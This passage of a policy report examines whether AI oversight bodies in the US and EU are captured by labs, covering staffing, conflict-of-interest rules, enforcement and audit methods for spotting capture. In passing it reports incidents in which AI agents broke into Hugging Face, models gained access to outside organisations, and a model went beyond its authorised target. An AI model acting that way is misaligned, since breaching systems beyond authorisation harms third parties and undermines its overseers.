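Officials with no ties to the industry may lack relevant expertise, a risk that critics of lab alumni sometimes overlook. Cairncross is an example. He had worked in the first Trump White House and returned to the Republican National Committee for the 2024 campaign. When Trump nominated him as National Cyber Director, senators questioned his lack of experience in cybersecurity, but the Senate confirmed him.

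He then helped lead the government's response to Mythos and carry out the June executive order. He lost the job in November 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a person familiar with the change said Trump supported firing him because he lacked the credentials to do the job effectively. At the time, the government was being criticized for outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, which followed a rush to fix security flaws that AI systems had found.

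This explanation comes from one anonymous person, and it suited the new White House chief of staff, Stephen Miller, who had just made the change. Nobody has shown that a more expert director would have prevented the outages. The complaint does have some earlier support. In June, Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough, although they were also competing with him for control of AI policy. Cairncross's head of policy was preparing to leave at about the same time, which Axios described as a further loss of technical expertise.

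The case is reasonable evidence that inexperience does harm, though how much is unknown. His replacement, Kirsten Davies, was the Pentagon's chief information officer and had been a senior cybersecurity executive at companies including Unilever. The White House thus found someone with industry experience who had not worked at a frontier lab. Finding such a person is easier in cybersecurity, which almost every large company needs, than in testing frontier models, which only a few organisations do.

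### The Super Intelligence Force and the centre's independence

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that adopted "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI. By the next day NIST had updated its general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), and CAISI received its current name that autumn. The change of name is plainly political and is little evidence of how the testers work, except that the president's preferences can affect even the name of a technical office.

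On 4 October, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a body to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice-chairs: Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael of the Pentagon and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. None is a former frontier-lab researcher, though Kupor was a senior partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Michael was an executive at Uber. Sacks takes part from outside. The force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including AI risks, civil liberties and the dangers of excessive regulation.

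Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, notes that the force has no statutory authority, so it can recommend rules but cannot impose them on a lab. It is to examine whether labs should have a legal duty to tell the government about hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. Kupor has said that the government will not "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work", according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. In the autumn of 2026 the reporting duty was still only a topic for study, but if the force recommended it and Congress passed it, that would be a serious point against the idea that former investors always protect technology companies.

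Two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI to report to it informally, in addition to its existing superiors. They spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute its findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre attention and perhaps money.

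Both could turn out to be right. CAISI has been fairly good at finding things out but poor at getting anyone to act on its findings, as its absence from Gold Eagle showed. A direct line to the White House could help with that. But an informal arrangement leaves few records, so if someone softened a worrying result about an American model before it reached the president, outsiders could not tell who had done it. The arrangement also gives companies an easier way to gain influence than placing former staff among the testers, because they only have to persuade the officials the testers report to.

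## The European Union's AI Office: the record

Until August 2026, the EU AI Office depended on companies' goodwill for access to their models, as UK AISI still does. That spring, British testers were publishing results on Anthropic's Mythos while the European Commission was still pressing the company for access. OpenAI took the opportunity to offer the Commission its latest model, as LaCasse describes in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. George Osborne, a former British chancellor, led the talks for OpenAI.

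Since 2 August the office has been able to demand access, so its officials have less need to stay on good terms with a lab. But leniency could do more harm than in Britain, where a tester who plays down a flaw misinforms ministers. A European official who does the same could save a company from a fine or an order to withdraw its product.

### The staff

A unit called A3 supervises the most advanced models. Shortly before the new powers began, it had 37 staff according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, citing Politico, and 36 according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. The Commission counted over 40 and said that cybersecurity was a particularly common technical background. A3 and the unit for regulation and compliance had 71 people between them, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission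 Expands Staffing*. For comparison, the Commission aimed to have 202 full-time posts for enforcing its law on online platforms by the end of 2025, as Virkkunen (2025) told the European Parliament in *Answer for question E-001868/25*.

The Commission has not published how many of the AI Office's staff used to work at a frontier lab, and it usually withholds the names of junior officials. The few known names suggest a mixture:

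- Simon Möller, who leads work on AI safety, came from Google in Zurich.
- Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first employee, came from Oxford and RAND.
- Friederike Grosse-Holz came from UK AISI.
- Wout Schellaert had run safety evaluations for OpenAI as an outside contractor in 2023. He joined the Commission in early 2025 and has since left.

The Commission built the AI Office out of an existing directorate, and a career official rather than a lab alumnus runs its A3 unit. A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, when Matthieu Delescluse got the job. He has a doctorate in neuroscience and had worked on telecoms policy and mobile roaming charges, but had no direct experience in AI safety. The office's lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate, is a computer science professor at Oxford.

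In 2024 the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, argued in *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces* that the office needed staff at every level, from scientific advisers to policy officers, who had worked at frontier AI companies. It pointed to the British and American AI safety institutes, which had recruited such people within months.

### Pay, contracts and conflicts of interest

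The Commission had trouble competing for these people. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, jobs advertised in 2025 paid between $55,000 and $120,000 a year, lightly taxed, while technical staff at top AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Recruitment took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. At least two of the office's staff left that year for UK AISI, another oversight body.

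Nationality rules also reduce the number of lab alumni the office can hire. Applicants for its contract posts must be EU citizens, which excludes most American and British researchers. The Commission told Euronews (2025) that EU institutions can employ other nationals under certain conditions. Such appointments can be politically difficult. Fiona Scott Morton, an American economist chosen for a senior competition post, withdrew after a backlash from critics including the French president.

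In July 2026 the Commission invited applications for about 40 more enforcement posts in 2027, if the budget allows. The posts are for lawyers, paralegals and operations staff as well as technology specialists. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) offers a one-year contract, renewable for up to six years in total. Anyone hired this way will eventually need another job, and may start looking for one within months of arriving. Short contracts can bring in people with recent experience, but they also strengthen the future-employment incentive, and some recruits will leave soon after learning how to run a case.

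The recruitment notice has only one sentence on conflicts of interest, and it makes the posts subject to the rules on them. Those rules are mainly in the EU's Staff Regulations, which bar officials from handling a matter in which a personal interest could impair their independence. For two years after leaving, officials must tell their institution about any new job. If the job relates to their work in their last three years of service and could conflict with the institution's legitimate interests, the institution can forbid it or attach conditions. Similar duties apply to contract staff.

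The public must rely on the Commission to enforce these rules, because outsiders cannot check whether an unnamed official who used to work for Google is helping to decide a case about Google.

The Commission gave more detail about Jim Hagemann Snabe, its unpaid special envoy for industrial AI, who does not work for the AI Office. It said it had checked his outside activities before appointing him, and that he would suspend his roles on the board of the software company C3.ai and the advisory board of Google Cloud until his term ends in March 2027. Agence Europe's *European Commission says it has put “robust safeguards” in place* (2026) reports that the Commission also set conditions for his possible return to industry. Suspending a role is weaker than giving it up, because he can expect to go back, but the public at least knows which companies to watch.

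### Outside experts

The AI Act gives the office a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, which first met in the summer of 2026. The panel advises on which models pose systemic (large-scale) risks and how to evaluate them. It can also formally alert the office to a model it considers dangerous, and the Commission can appoint panel members to carry out an evaluation.

Panel members must be independent of every AI provider, and the Act requires each of them to declare their interests publicly. The public can therefore learn more about an adviser's ties than about those of most officials who will handle a case. The independence rule doesn't necessarily exclude former lab employees. Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Enforcement Takes Shape* lists frontier AI development among the panel members' fields.

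The office also pays for technical help. In 2025 it invited bids for contracts worth about €9 million in total to model and test dangers such as biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. The contracts give it access to specialists it could not easily recruit. But the small safety unit still has to judge their work, and specialist firms may also want AI companies as clients.

The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Officials who can run a model there will have less reason to accept a company's own results.

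### How experts drafted the code of practice

The AI Act sets broad duties for developers, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. The code of practice for general-purpose AI turns these duties into more specific commitments, in three chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show another way that it obeys the law.

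The AI Office organised the drafting and chose 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs. Most came from universities and research organisations, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the opening session in September 2024, and the final text followed in July 2025 after three drafts.

AI developers could also attend separate workshops with the chairs during each round of drafting. The Commission said this was because the code was mainly addressed to them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate influence on politics, objected in April 2025 that the workshops gave the largest companies privileged access. They argued that other participants had far fewer chances to be heard, and that industry pressure had weakened the text. The Commission presented the code as the work of independent experts who had considered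 comments from academics, copyright holders and civil society as well as companies.

Both accounts can be true. Developers know which tests they can run and how long those take, so drafters who never met them could easily have written impractical rules. The same meetings let companies describe an expensive duty as an impossible one, with nobody from the other side present to disagree. To show capture, critics would need to trace particular changes to the workshops and show that those changes made the public worse off.

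Companies' reactions to the code do not settle the matter either. Meta's refusal to sign suggests that the code was not simply what industry wanted. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and some frontier developers were interested in using it as a worldwide baseline. The signatories may have judged the code reasonable, or it may have required little that they were not already doing.

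The companies could influence the code without former employees inside the Commission, because they could talk directly to the people writing it.

Labs also influence what the code means in practice. Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* that providers still partly define compliance, safety and even "frontier" by their own criteria. For example, a lab chooses when it has tested enough, but does not have to disclose that this was a choice. Martino Lena proposes a public list of such choices, which would make them visible but leave the decisions to the companies.

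### Enforcement since August 2026

The office used its new powers within a month, issuing its first formal requests for information in two sets. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

One set of requests concerned security, independent evaluations, and how companies monitor their models after release. The Commission did not publish a list of recipients, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews, the requests concerned incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face and Anthropic's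 models gained access to three outside organisations. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient.

The other set went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Starting with companies that have done neither is reasonable, but it could also teach companies that informal talks are a way to avoid formal scrutiny. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, describes the office's supervision before August as "very cooperative".

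A formal request must state its legal basis and a deadline, and warn of fines for false or incomplete answers. If the answers are inadequate, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can also interview a company's staff during an investigation. People who work with a provider can now report wrongdoing anonymously through a secure inbox. According to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), officials can use the inbox to ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. The inbox is a useful protection against information capture because it gives officials facts that a company's managers have not selected.

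On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that providers should "get their house in order" and that the EU could recall a model in an extreme case. Cornelißen (2026) observes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had never before publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. But by early December, no order or fine against a provider of general-purpose models under the new powers was publicly known.

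### Why there has been no fine

Some politicians already think enforcement is too weak. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's working methods did not suit such a fast-moving field (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Voss belongs to the same party as the Commission's president, so he had little partisan reason to attack the Commission.

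The best explanation for the absence of a fine is that four months is a short time to collect evidence, hear a company's defence and write a decision that will survive in court. Under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large online platforms, the Commission imposed its first fines in April 2025, more than a year after the main duties began to apply. The AI Act may also not cover the most obvious cases. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the Hugging Face attack happened during a test. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, so a cautious official with no ties to industry might also wait.

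**A shortage of experts** better explains why the office was so unprepared. The safety unit lacked a permanent head for about 18 months, and in September 2026 the Commission was still working on its test environments. The shortage may matter more in the coming months, because checking 30 companies' answers to a questionnaire is much harder than sending it. A lab that sends thousands of pages of test results could overwhelm a unit of this size without hiding anything.

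**Capture** has less support so far. The office sent formal demands to two of the most powerful labs less than a month after gaining that power, and it rejected their voluntary disclosures as inadequate. In July 2026 the Commission also fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act, so it is willing to punish a large American technology company, although different officials handle those cases. The drafting of the code is more concerning, because companies had private access during the process and the public cannot easily see what they gained.

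Pressure from the Commission's leaders is harder to rule out. Uuk summarises New York Times reporting that fears about competitiveness had slowed the Act's implementation, and that the leaders had not decided whether to regulate AI more strictly. If they decide against it, the staff may be unable to get a fine approved even with strong evidence.

Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the labs. That would let officials see how a company makes its decisions and rely less on documents it prepares for them. But it could also expose them to the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank regulators stationed on site.

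## How to tell whether an oversight body is captured

Four months without a fine could mean that the EU AI Office is captured, short of experts or careful. Outsiders face the same uncertainty with every oversight body, because usually only the officials who made a lenient decision know why.

### Why weak enforcement proves little

Most research on capture falls well short of Carpenter and Moss's test, which requires a stated public interest, a move away from it, and evidence that the industry helped cause the move. In *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, Carpenter (2014) points out that generations of scholars have found that agencies' decisions matched what the industry wanted, but few have ruled out other explanations. For instance, the public and the industry may want the same thing on a particular question.

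In 1992, for example, the economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large firms had stopped asking for changes to the American limits on cotton dust once they complied with them. He presumed that the firms now valued the limits as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss reply that the limits could also have survived through inertia, because the American system makes any policy hard to change, or because the public supported them. They quote the economist Roger Noll, who warned that every regulation moves money from somebody to somebody else, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed".

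Lenient enforcement has many possible causes too. Moss and Carpenter review several in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of their book. At the American mine safety agency, political appointees affected enforcement in addition to any influence from the industry. The offshore drilling agency, often cited as an example of capture, was under pressure from oil companies, but voters and legislators had also given it aims that were hard to reconcile. On complex subjects, officials who sincerely pursue the public interest may still appear to favour companies, because they need information that only the companies have. Officials who test AI systems are in much the same position.

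There is no agreed scale for capture. The Regulatory Review's *The Elusiveness of Regulatory Capture* asks whether one slightly weakened rule, or one inspection that never took place, would be enough to count as capture. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggested that a widely accepted "index" of capture might make officials more alert to undue influence. He was less sure who could compile it, because courts are poorly suited to the job, inspectors general (the American government's internal watchdogs) are probably too busy, and universities increasingly depend on money from government and companies.

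### Eight indicators

Nobody has compiled such an index for AI. The table lists eight things an auditor with access to an oversight body's files could measure.

| Indicator | Data needed | What capture predicts | An innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of findings for testers' former employers and for other labs | A grade for every finding; each tester's past jobs | Milder findings for former employers | Those labs have better safeguards |
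| Share of evaluations published, by company | A list of all evaluations, including unpublished ones | Fewer publications about favoured companies | Some models' results would be more useful to attackers |
| Time from finding to publication | The date of each finding and of its publication | Long delays for bad news about favoured companies | Serious flaws take longer to repair |
| Edits made at a company's request | Drafts, the company's comments and the final text | Softer conclusions without a technical reason | The company corrected real errors |
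| Share of findings followed by a change | A list of findings; later tests of the same weakness | Few changes, or only cheap ones | The body has no power to insist, or nobody knows a repair |
| Meetings with labs and with others | The diaries of all relevant staff | Labs dominate, especially just before decisions | Testers have to meet the labs whose models they test |
| Recusals recorded | A register of interests; the names of those who worked on each evaluation | Few recusals despite many ties | Managers kept people away from their old employers' models from the start |
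| Destinations of departing staff | The next job of everyone who left; their earlier decisions | Testers were milder to labs that later hired them | Testers who admired a lab's work both graded it well and wanted to work there |

Some signs of capture are easy to misread even with complete data. Suppose a body publishes nine findings about a company, each after ten days, and withholds a tenth finding for two years. Its average delay for published findings is ten days, which looks excellent. To detect the problem, an auditor would have to count the tenth finding as still waiting.

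The share of findings followed by a change has a similar weakness. If testers report 20 flaws and the company repairs 18, the rate is 90 per cent, but the two it ignored may be the only ones that could have caused deaths. Testers who knew that auditors tracked this rate could also raise it by reporting more trivial flaws. Auditors should therefore calculate a separate rate for severe findings.

An auditor should sort a company's edits to a draft report by what they do. The company might ask for 40 changes and get 30. The public has lost little if 25 of those remove details that would help an attacker, but if the other five change "severe" to "moderate", the auditor should ask what evidence the company offered for each.

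Counting meetings shows who had the chance to persuade officials, but not whether they succeeded. An agency's written acknowledgement of a comment can also be misleading evidence of influence. Tran and colleagues describe a study by Love of 854 American federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, which found that roughly two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, particularly those from well-resourced groups, apparently to help the rule survive a court challenge.

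Of the eight kinds of evidence, edits come closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's full test, because a draft with a company's comments on it can show both what the company did and what changed as a result. The severity of findings may show that decisions shifted, but not who caused the shift. Recusals and later jobs mostly concern opportunity and motive, and Carpenter and Moss do not accept motive as a substitute for evidence of action.

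### What outsiders could calculate today

Outsiders could track where departing staff go fairly well from online career histories, as Lucca, Seru and Trebbi did for American bank regulators. UK AISI has just over 100 technical staff, so a patient researcher could probably trace most of those who have left. Linking their new jobs to their earlier decisions would be much harder, since the institute does not publish who tested which model.

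The time from finding to publication is usually unknown because testers rarely say when they found something. The August 2026 incident report is an exception, as it appeared seven days after the last of the actions it described. For other reports, a researcher could count from the day a company announced or released the model. UK AISI published its findings on Anthropic's Mythos after 6 days and on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after 25. For Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in 2024, the British and American testers took about four weeks. The shortest and longest of these three delays both involved Anthropic models, so a single delay is poor evidence of favouritism.

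Outsiders can't calculate the share of evaluations published, because they can count the reports that name each company's models but not the tests that led to no report. This makes it hard to interpret the absence of Google's Gemini from the titles on UK AISI's blog. For CAISI, the figure would be misleading even if it were available, because the reported order to stop publishing would lower the testers' score for a decision that other officials made.

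Britain and the European Commission publish lists of meetings that ministers, commissioners and some senior officials hold with outside organisations, but these lists would not normally include a call between a tester and a lab's engineer. Companies sometimes announce that they have repaired a flaw, but these few examples don't show how often companies repair flaws.

No oversight body publishes any of the three records that would be most useful for judging lab alumni: a complete list of graded findings alongside its testers' past employers, a record of the edits that companies asked for, and a register of recusals from particular evaluations. An oversight body could show all three to an outside auditor in confidence without publicly revealing how to break a safeguard.

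### How little a small sample can show

Suppose an auditor gets the files of a testing body that has completed 20 evaluations, ten of models from labs where members of the testing team used to work and ten of models from other labs.

| Models tested | Severe finding | No severe finding |
|---|---:|---:|
| Other labs | 8 | 2 |
| Former employers | 5 | 5 |

Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large if testers treated their old companies the same as others.

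Of the 13 severe findings in the 20 evaluations, eight concerned other labs and five concerned former employers, with ten evaluations in each group. If a company's identity made no difference, the severe findings would be distributed between the groups at random. A gap at least this large, in either direction, would then occur in 64,636 of the 184,756 possible ways to divide the evaluations into two groups of ten, or 35 per cent. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore about 0.35, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05 before they dismiss chance as an explanation. Even a split of nine to four would give 0.057.

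A non-significant result does not show that the testers are impartial. Suppose they do favour former employers, and in the long run report severe findings in only 50 per cent of those evaluations, compared with 80 per cent for other labs. With ten evaluations in each group, an auditor using this test would get a *p*-value below 0.05, and so detect the favouritism, only about 13 per cent of the time.

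More data would help, but only slowly. If the rates stayed at 80 and 50 per cent, the *p*-value would fall to about 0.10 with 20 evaluations in each group, and to about 0.03 with 30. A body that completed ten major evaluations a year would need six years to reach 60, and by then most of the models, and probably many of the testers, would be different.

Even a very low *p*-value would not rule out an innocent explanation for milder findings. A lab that employs many safety researchers may have good safeguards, and some of those researchers may later move to government. Their old lab would then get milder findings because its safeguards were good.

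### Better designs

**Blind re-grading** deals with that explanation directly. The body removes the company's name from past findings and asks people who did not work on them to grade their severity again. Suppose the scale runs from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), with these invented averages:

| Findings about | Original grade | Blind grade | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Other labs | 3.6 | 3.5 | +0.1 |
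| Former employers | 2.9 | 3.4 | −0.5 |

The blind graders also rate the former employers' flaws as slightly less serious (3.4 against 3.5), so some of the original gap was fair. But the original testers scored those flaws half a point lower than the blind graders did, and scored the others a little higher. Subtracting the blind graders' gap from the original gap gives an estimate of favouritism of 0.6 points. The method is cheap, and it gets more information from each evaluation than a yes or no would, because one report may contain a dozen findings.

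Removing the names does not always hide the company, since a specialist may recognise a model from its style or from the safeguard that failed. The auditor can check for this by asking the graders to guess the company and seeing whether they do better than chance. A more serious limit is that re-grading covers only the flaws that were written down. Daniel, the invented official who honestly saw no need to try one expensive attack, would do very well in a blind re-grading, because his reports would leave out any flaw that only that attack might have revealed.

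Random assignment, which was much of what made the patent study convincing, could expose a case like Daniel's. A testing body could give each new model to two small teams, chosen by lot, with a former employee of the company on only one of them. Because both teams would test the same safeguards, a difference in their findings couldn't be due to one group of labs having better safeguards.

Having two teams test each model, one of them with a former employee of its developer, would not rule out chance. If the teams disagreed on three models and the former employee's team was milder each time, luck alone would make all three disagreements go the same way 25 per cent of the time. With six disagreements, the figure falls to about 3 per cent. Testing everything twice is also expensive for a body the size of CAISI, and a strict recusal rule would forbid the experiment because it requires people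 to test their former employers' models. A body with such a rule could still assign its other testers at random and check whether those who later joined a lab had treated it more leniently.

An auditor can **compare the body's verdicts with those of outside evaluators** without changing how the body works. If an independent evaluator such as METR tests the same model, the auditor can see whether the government's verdict was milder. One milder verdict is weak evidence of capture, because the two may have had different tools, time or access. It would be more suspicious if the government's testers were about as strict as the outsiders on most companies' models but consistently milder on those of their own former employers.

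Comparing an oversight body's results with those of other testers works only if both measure the same thing. For example, OpenAI and UK AISI reported very different results on how often GPT-6 Astra went beyond its authorised target, but they had run different tests. Outside evaluators are not a neutral standard either. The Associated Press notes that OpenAI and Anthropic can limit evaluators' access and do without their evaluations. Some evaluators also have founders or staff who came from the labs. If they and government testers had learned the same blind spot there, their agreement would be falsely reassuring.

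An auditor can use any of these methods to show that testers treated some companies more leniently, but would still need drafts, emails or witnesses to show that a company caused this. If a blind re-grading identified one report as softened, and a message showed that the company had asked for exactly that change, the two together would be much stronger evidence than either alone.

### When a lab supports its overseer

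People sometimes treat a company's enthusiasm for its regulator as a sign of capture. OpenAI provided a good example in June 2026. According to Reuters' *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (2026), its chief executive, Sam Altman, went to Washington to ask Congress for more money for the Commerce Department's AI testing and to argue against any requirement that the government approve models before release.

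The request for money is weak evidence of capture by itself, because a lab has reasons to support an honest tester as well as a captured one. Competent government testing can reassure customers and find flaws that a company would want to fix before they become public. Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a body is captured, and that labs would publicly support 90 per cent of captured bodies and 70 per cent of honest ones. Of 100 such bodies, labs would support 18 of the 20 captured ones and 56 of the 80 honest ones. Learning that labs support a body should therefore raise that person's estimate that it is captured from 20 per cent to about 24 per cent (18 in 74).

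Many people outside the labs also wanted more funding for CAISI. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the government's AI Action Plan. Brian Babin, the Republican chairman of the House science committee, backed higher funding in *Opening Statement of Chairman Brian Babin at Full Committee Markup*. FedScoop reported that his colleague Jay Obernolte proposed an amendment for $100 million, then withdrew it because nobody could yet know exactly what the centre would need.

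The powers a company wants its overseer to have, or not to have, are more revealing. OpenAI set these out in a blueprint for federal law, which Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology examined line by line in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Khan explains that the most capable models would have to go through a CAISI evaluation before release, once the centre was ready. CAISI could recommend safeguards but could not block a model. The company would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed a legal deadline, even for lack of staff, the company could release the model without penalty.

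OpenAI was asking for a government with the capacity to understand and verify its claims, but one that would leave the decision to the company. That suits OpenAI, and Khan calls the deadline rule a reversal of normal precaution, because the model is released when the regulator is too busy to meet the deadline. But the blueprint is stricter than the current American system, which doesn't require labs to submit their models at all. And a company that only wanted to benefit from missed deadlines would have done better to keep CAISI underfunded. OpenAI's request for CAISI funding is easier to explain if it sincerely wants good testing, or wants something else in the same package.

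One candidate is the blueprint's proposal that federal law should override state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that if Congress did this before CAISI had working methods, it would remove the state rules without replacing them with anything effective. She is also concerned about who would write those methods. The blueprint proposes that CAISI work with developers and others on ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, and that it use measurements supplied by the developers. She argues that whoever defines the measure largely defines what counts as dangerous. This could become information capture even if CAISI never hired another person from a lab.

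Eight days after OpenAI's blueprint, Anthropic proposed a different kind of oversight, in which the government could block or reverse the release of models that failed its tests. The Miami Herald reports that this would apply only to companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. That threshold makes it hard to dismiss the plan as a barrier against small rivals, at least until they grow, but it doesn't show that Anthropic would be less keen to influence the regulator once it existed. Because the two leading labs disagreed on the most important power an overseer can have, "industry support" for CAISI is too vague to be evidence of much.

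A lab's reaction to an unfavourable finding would be a better test. If CAISI published a finding that drove away a major OpenAI customer, and OpenAI kept asking Congress to fund the centre, its support would be hard to explain as a reward for leniency. If OpenAI began lobbying for cuts instead, that would reflect badly on the company but rather well on the testers. Neither can happen until CAISI publishes its results on American models.

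## Building expertise without relying on lab alumni

A government that worries about how lab alumni will treat their old employers can get some of the expertise it needs from professors, intelligence officers, new graduates and outside firms. It can also require companies by law to hand over facts that officials would otherwise have to work out themselves. Industry can influence all of these sources too, though not always in the same way.

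### Academics

Academics can help a government understand what a model does and whether a test measures what it should. Some can start quickly, like the professors who joined the British taskforce in its first 11 weeks. Those who stay at their universities work more slowly, at the pace of research.

In February 2026, UK AISI announced the first 60 grants from its Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems do what people intend. New partners had brought the project's total funding to £27 million, or £450,000 per grant if spread evenly. That sum would pay about 60 of the institute's staff for three years at its maximum salary of £145,000, excluding pensions and computing power. An earlier scheme offered up to £200,000 for research on making society more resilient to AI.

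Grants are a poor way to get a new model tested next month. They are better for developing methods that testers will need in a few years, and for supporting a pool of specialists who have never depended on a lab for their salary.

A professor may still depend on a lab for computing power, research money or jobs for students. Public grants reduce the need for a company's money, but only the company can give access to its unreleased models. Outside partners add to a public fund's resources, but anyone who contributes also gains a stake in which questions get funded.

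### Intelligence officers and weapons scientists

Intelligence agencies have staff who know how real attackers work, and national laboratories have scientists cleared to handle weapons secrets. These specialists can judge whether a model's answer is dangerous, which a software engineer often cannot. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, for instance, helped review the simulated company network that UK AISI used to test GPT-6 Astra.

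Officers who already have security clearance can join a testing body quickly and on ordinary government pay, but most would have to learn how to get the best performance out of a language model. They contribute most to the state's understanding of threats and, after working with AI testers for a while, to verification.

Industry can influence security agencies as a supplier, because an agency that uses a lab's model in its operations has a reason to stay on good terms with the lab. Security agencies also bring their own assumptions. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that the Trump administration was framing model safety as a national-security matter that needs secrecy, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

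### Graduates trained in-house

Xander Davies was 25 when The New York Times watched his red team at work in May 2026. The institute was less than three years old, so he had become one of the leading government testers very soon after Harvard, though he is probably exceptional.

He had colleagues from OpenAI and DeepMind, so his career doesn't show that a testing body could have managed without lab alumni. If much of a tester's knowledge is unwritten, as supporters of lab alumni argue, somebody has to teach it to the graduates, but those teachers won't always need to come from a lab. Jade Leung travelled to Australia to meet government leaders the year before the country opened its own institute, and a new body like that can now learn from British testers instead of recruiting from California.

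Graduates cost less than lab veterans, though the body also has to pay for their trainers' time. The larger risk is that they leave for a lab after two or three years. Hiring people straight from college also does not stop them from favouring future employers, as the American patent examiners showed.

### Independent evaluators

A government can also pay an independent evaluator to run tests or check a company's claims. This is faster than training graduates because the evaluator already has staff and methods. The EU AI Office's contracts for outside testing, for example, are worth about €9 million.

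Evaluators can also investigate after something has gone wrong. METR and Redwood Research both reported on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Neither organisation has a legal right to a lab's records, so they can investigate what happened inside a company's systems only to the extent that the company agrees to show them.

The main weakness of voluntary evaluation is that evaluators depend on labs for access to frontier models. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluators, according to the Associated Press. But a lab could shorten the testing period, withhold internal documents, refuse permission to publish, or choose a different evaluator for its next model. An evaluator has to consider this before publishing a harsh report.

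Hiring evaluators does not necessarily avoid lab alumni either. METR grew out of ARC Evals, which began inside Paul Christiano's nonprofit, and both Christiano and Heidy Khlaaf of Trail of Bits had worked at OpenAI. These examples don't show how many evaluators are lab alumni, and evaluators have no general duty to publish their staff's previous employers. A government that replaces lab alumni with contractors may still rely on lab alumni, while knowing less about their shareholdings and plans for future jobs.

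### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It creates no new regulatory requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks:

- technical controls that monitor a model during training and use, and that should stop it from hacking into other systems;
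- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an external auditor or evaluator that checks them again;
- an independent committee of the company's board, which hears from the internal team and the outside auditor and sees that the company fixes problems.

Under the accord, the companies are to meet regularly to set standards and best practices themselves. It doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." By November the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept their promises.

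An outside auditor could still catch failures that a company's own staff had missed or preferred not to mention. But the accord adds little to the state's capacity, because the auditor reports to the board. If the auditor finds a serious weakness and the board decides not to fix it, the terms don't ensure that officials find out. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role is left for government testing if the largest companies set up their own systems and hire their own evaluators.

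Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to admit embedded evaluators, who would work inside the companies. These evaluators might hear an engineer's objection that never makes it into the final report, but they run the same risk of cultural capture as the EU safety teams that Hungary has proposed. Because their access depends on a pledge, they can stay only as long as the company wants.

### Compulsory audits in Illinois

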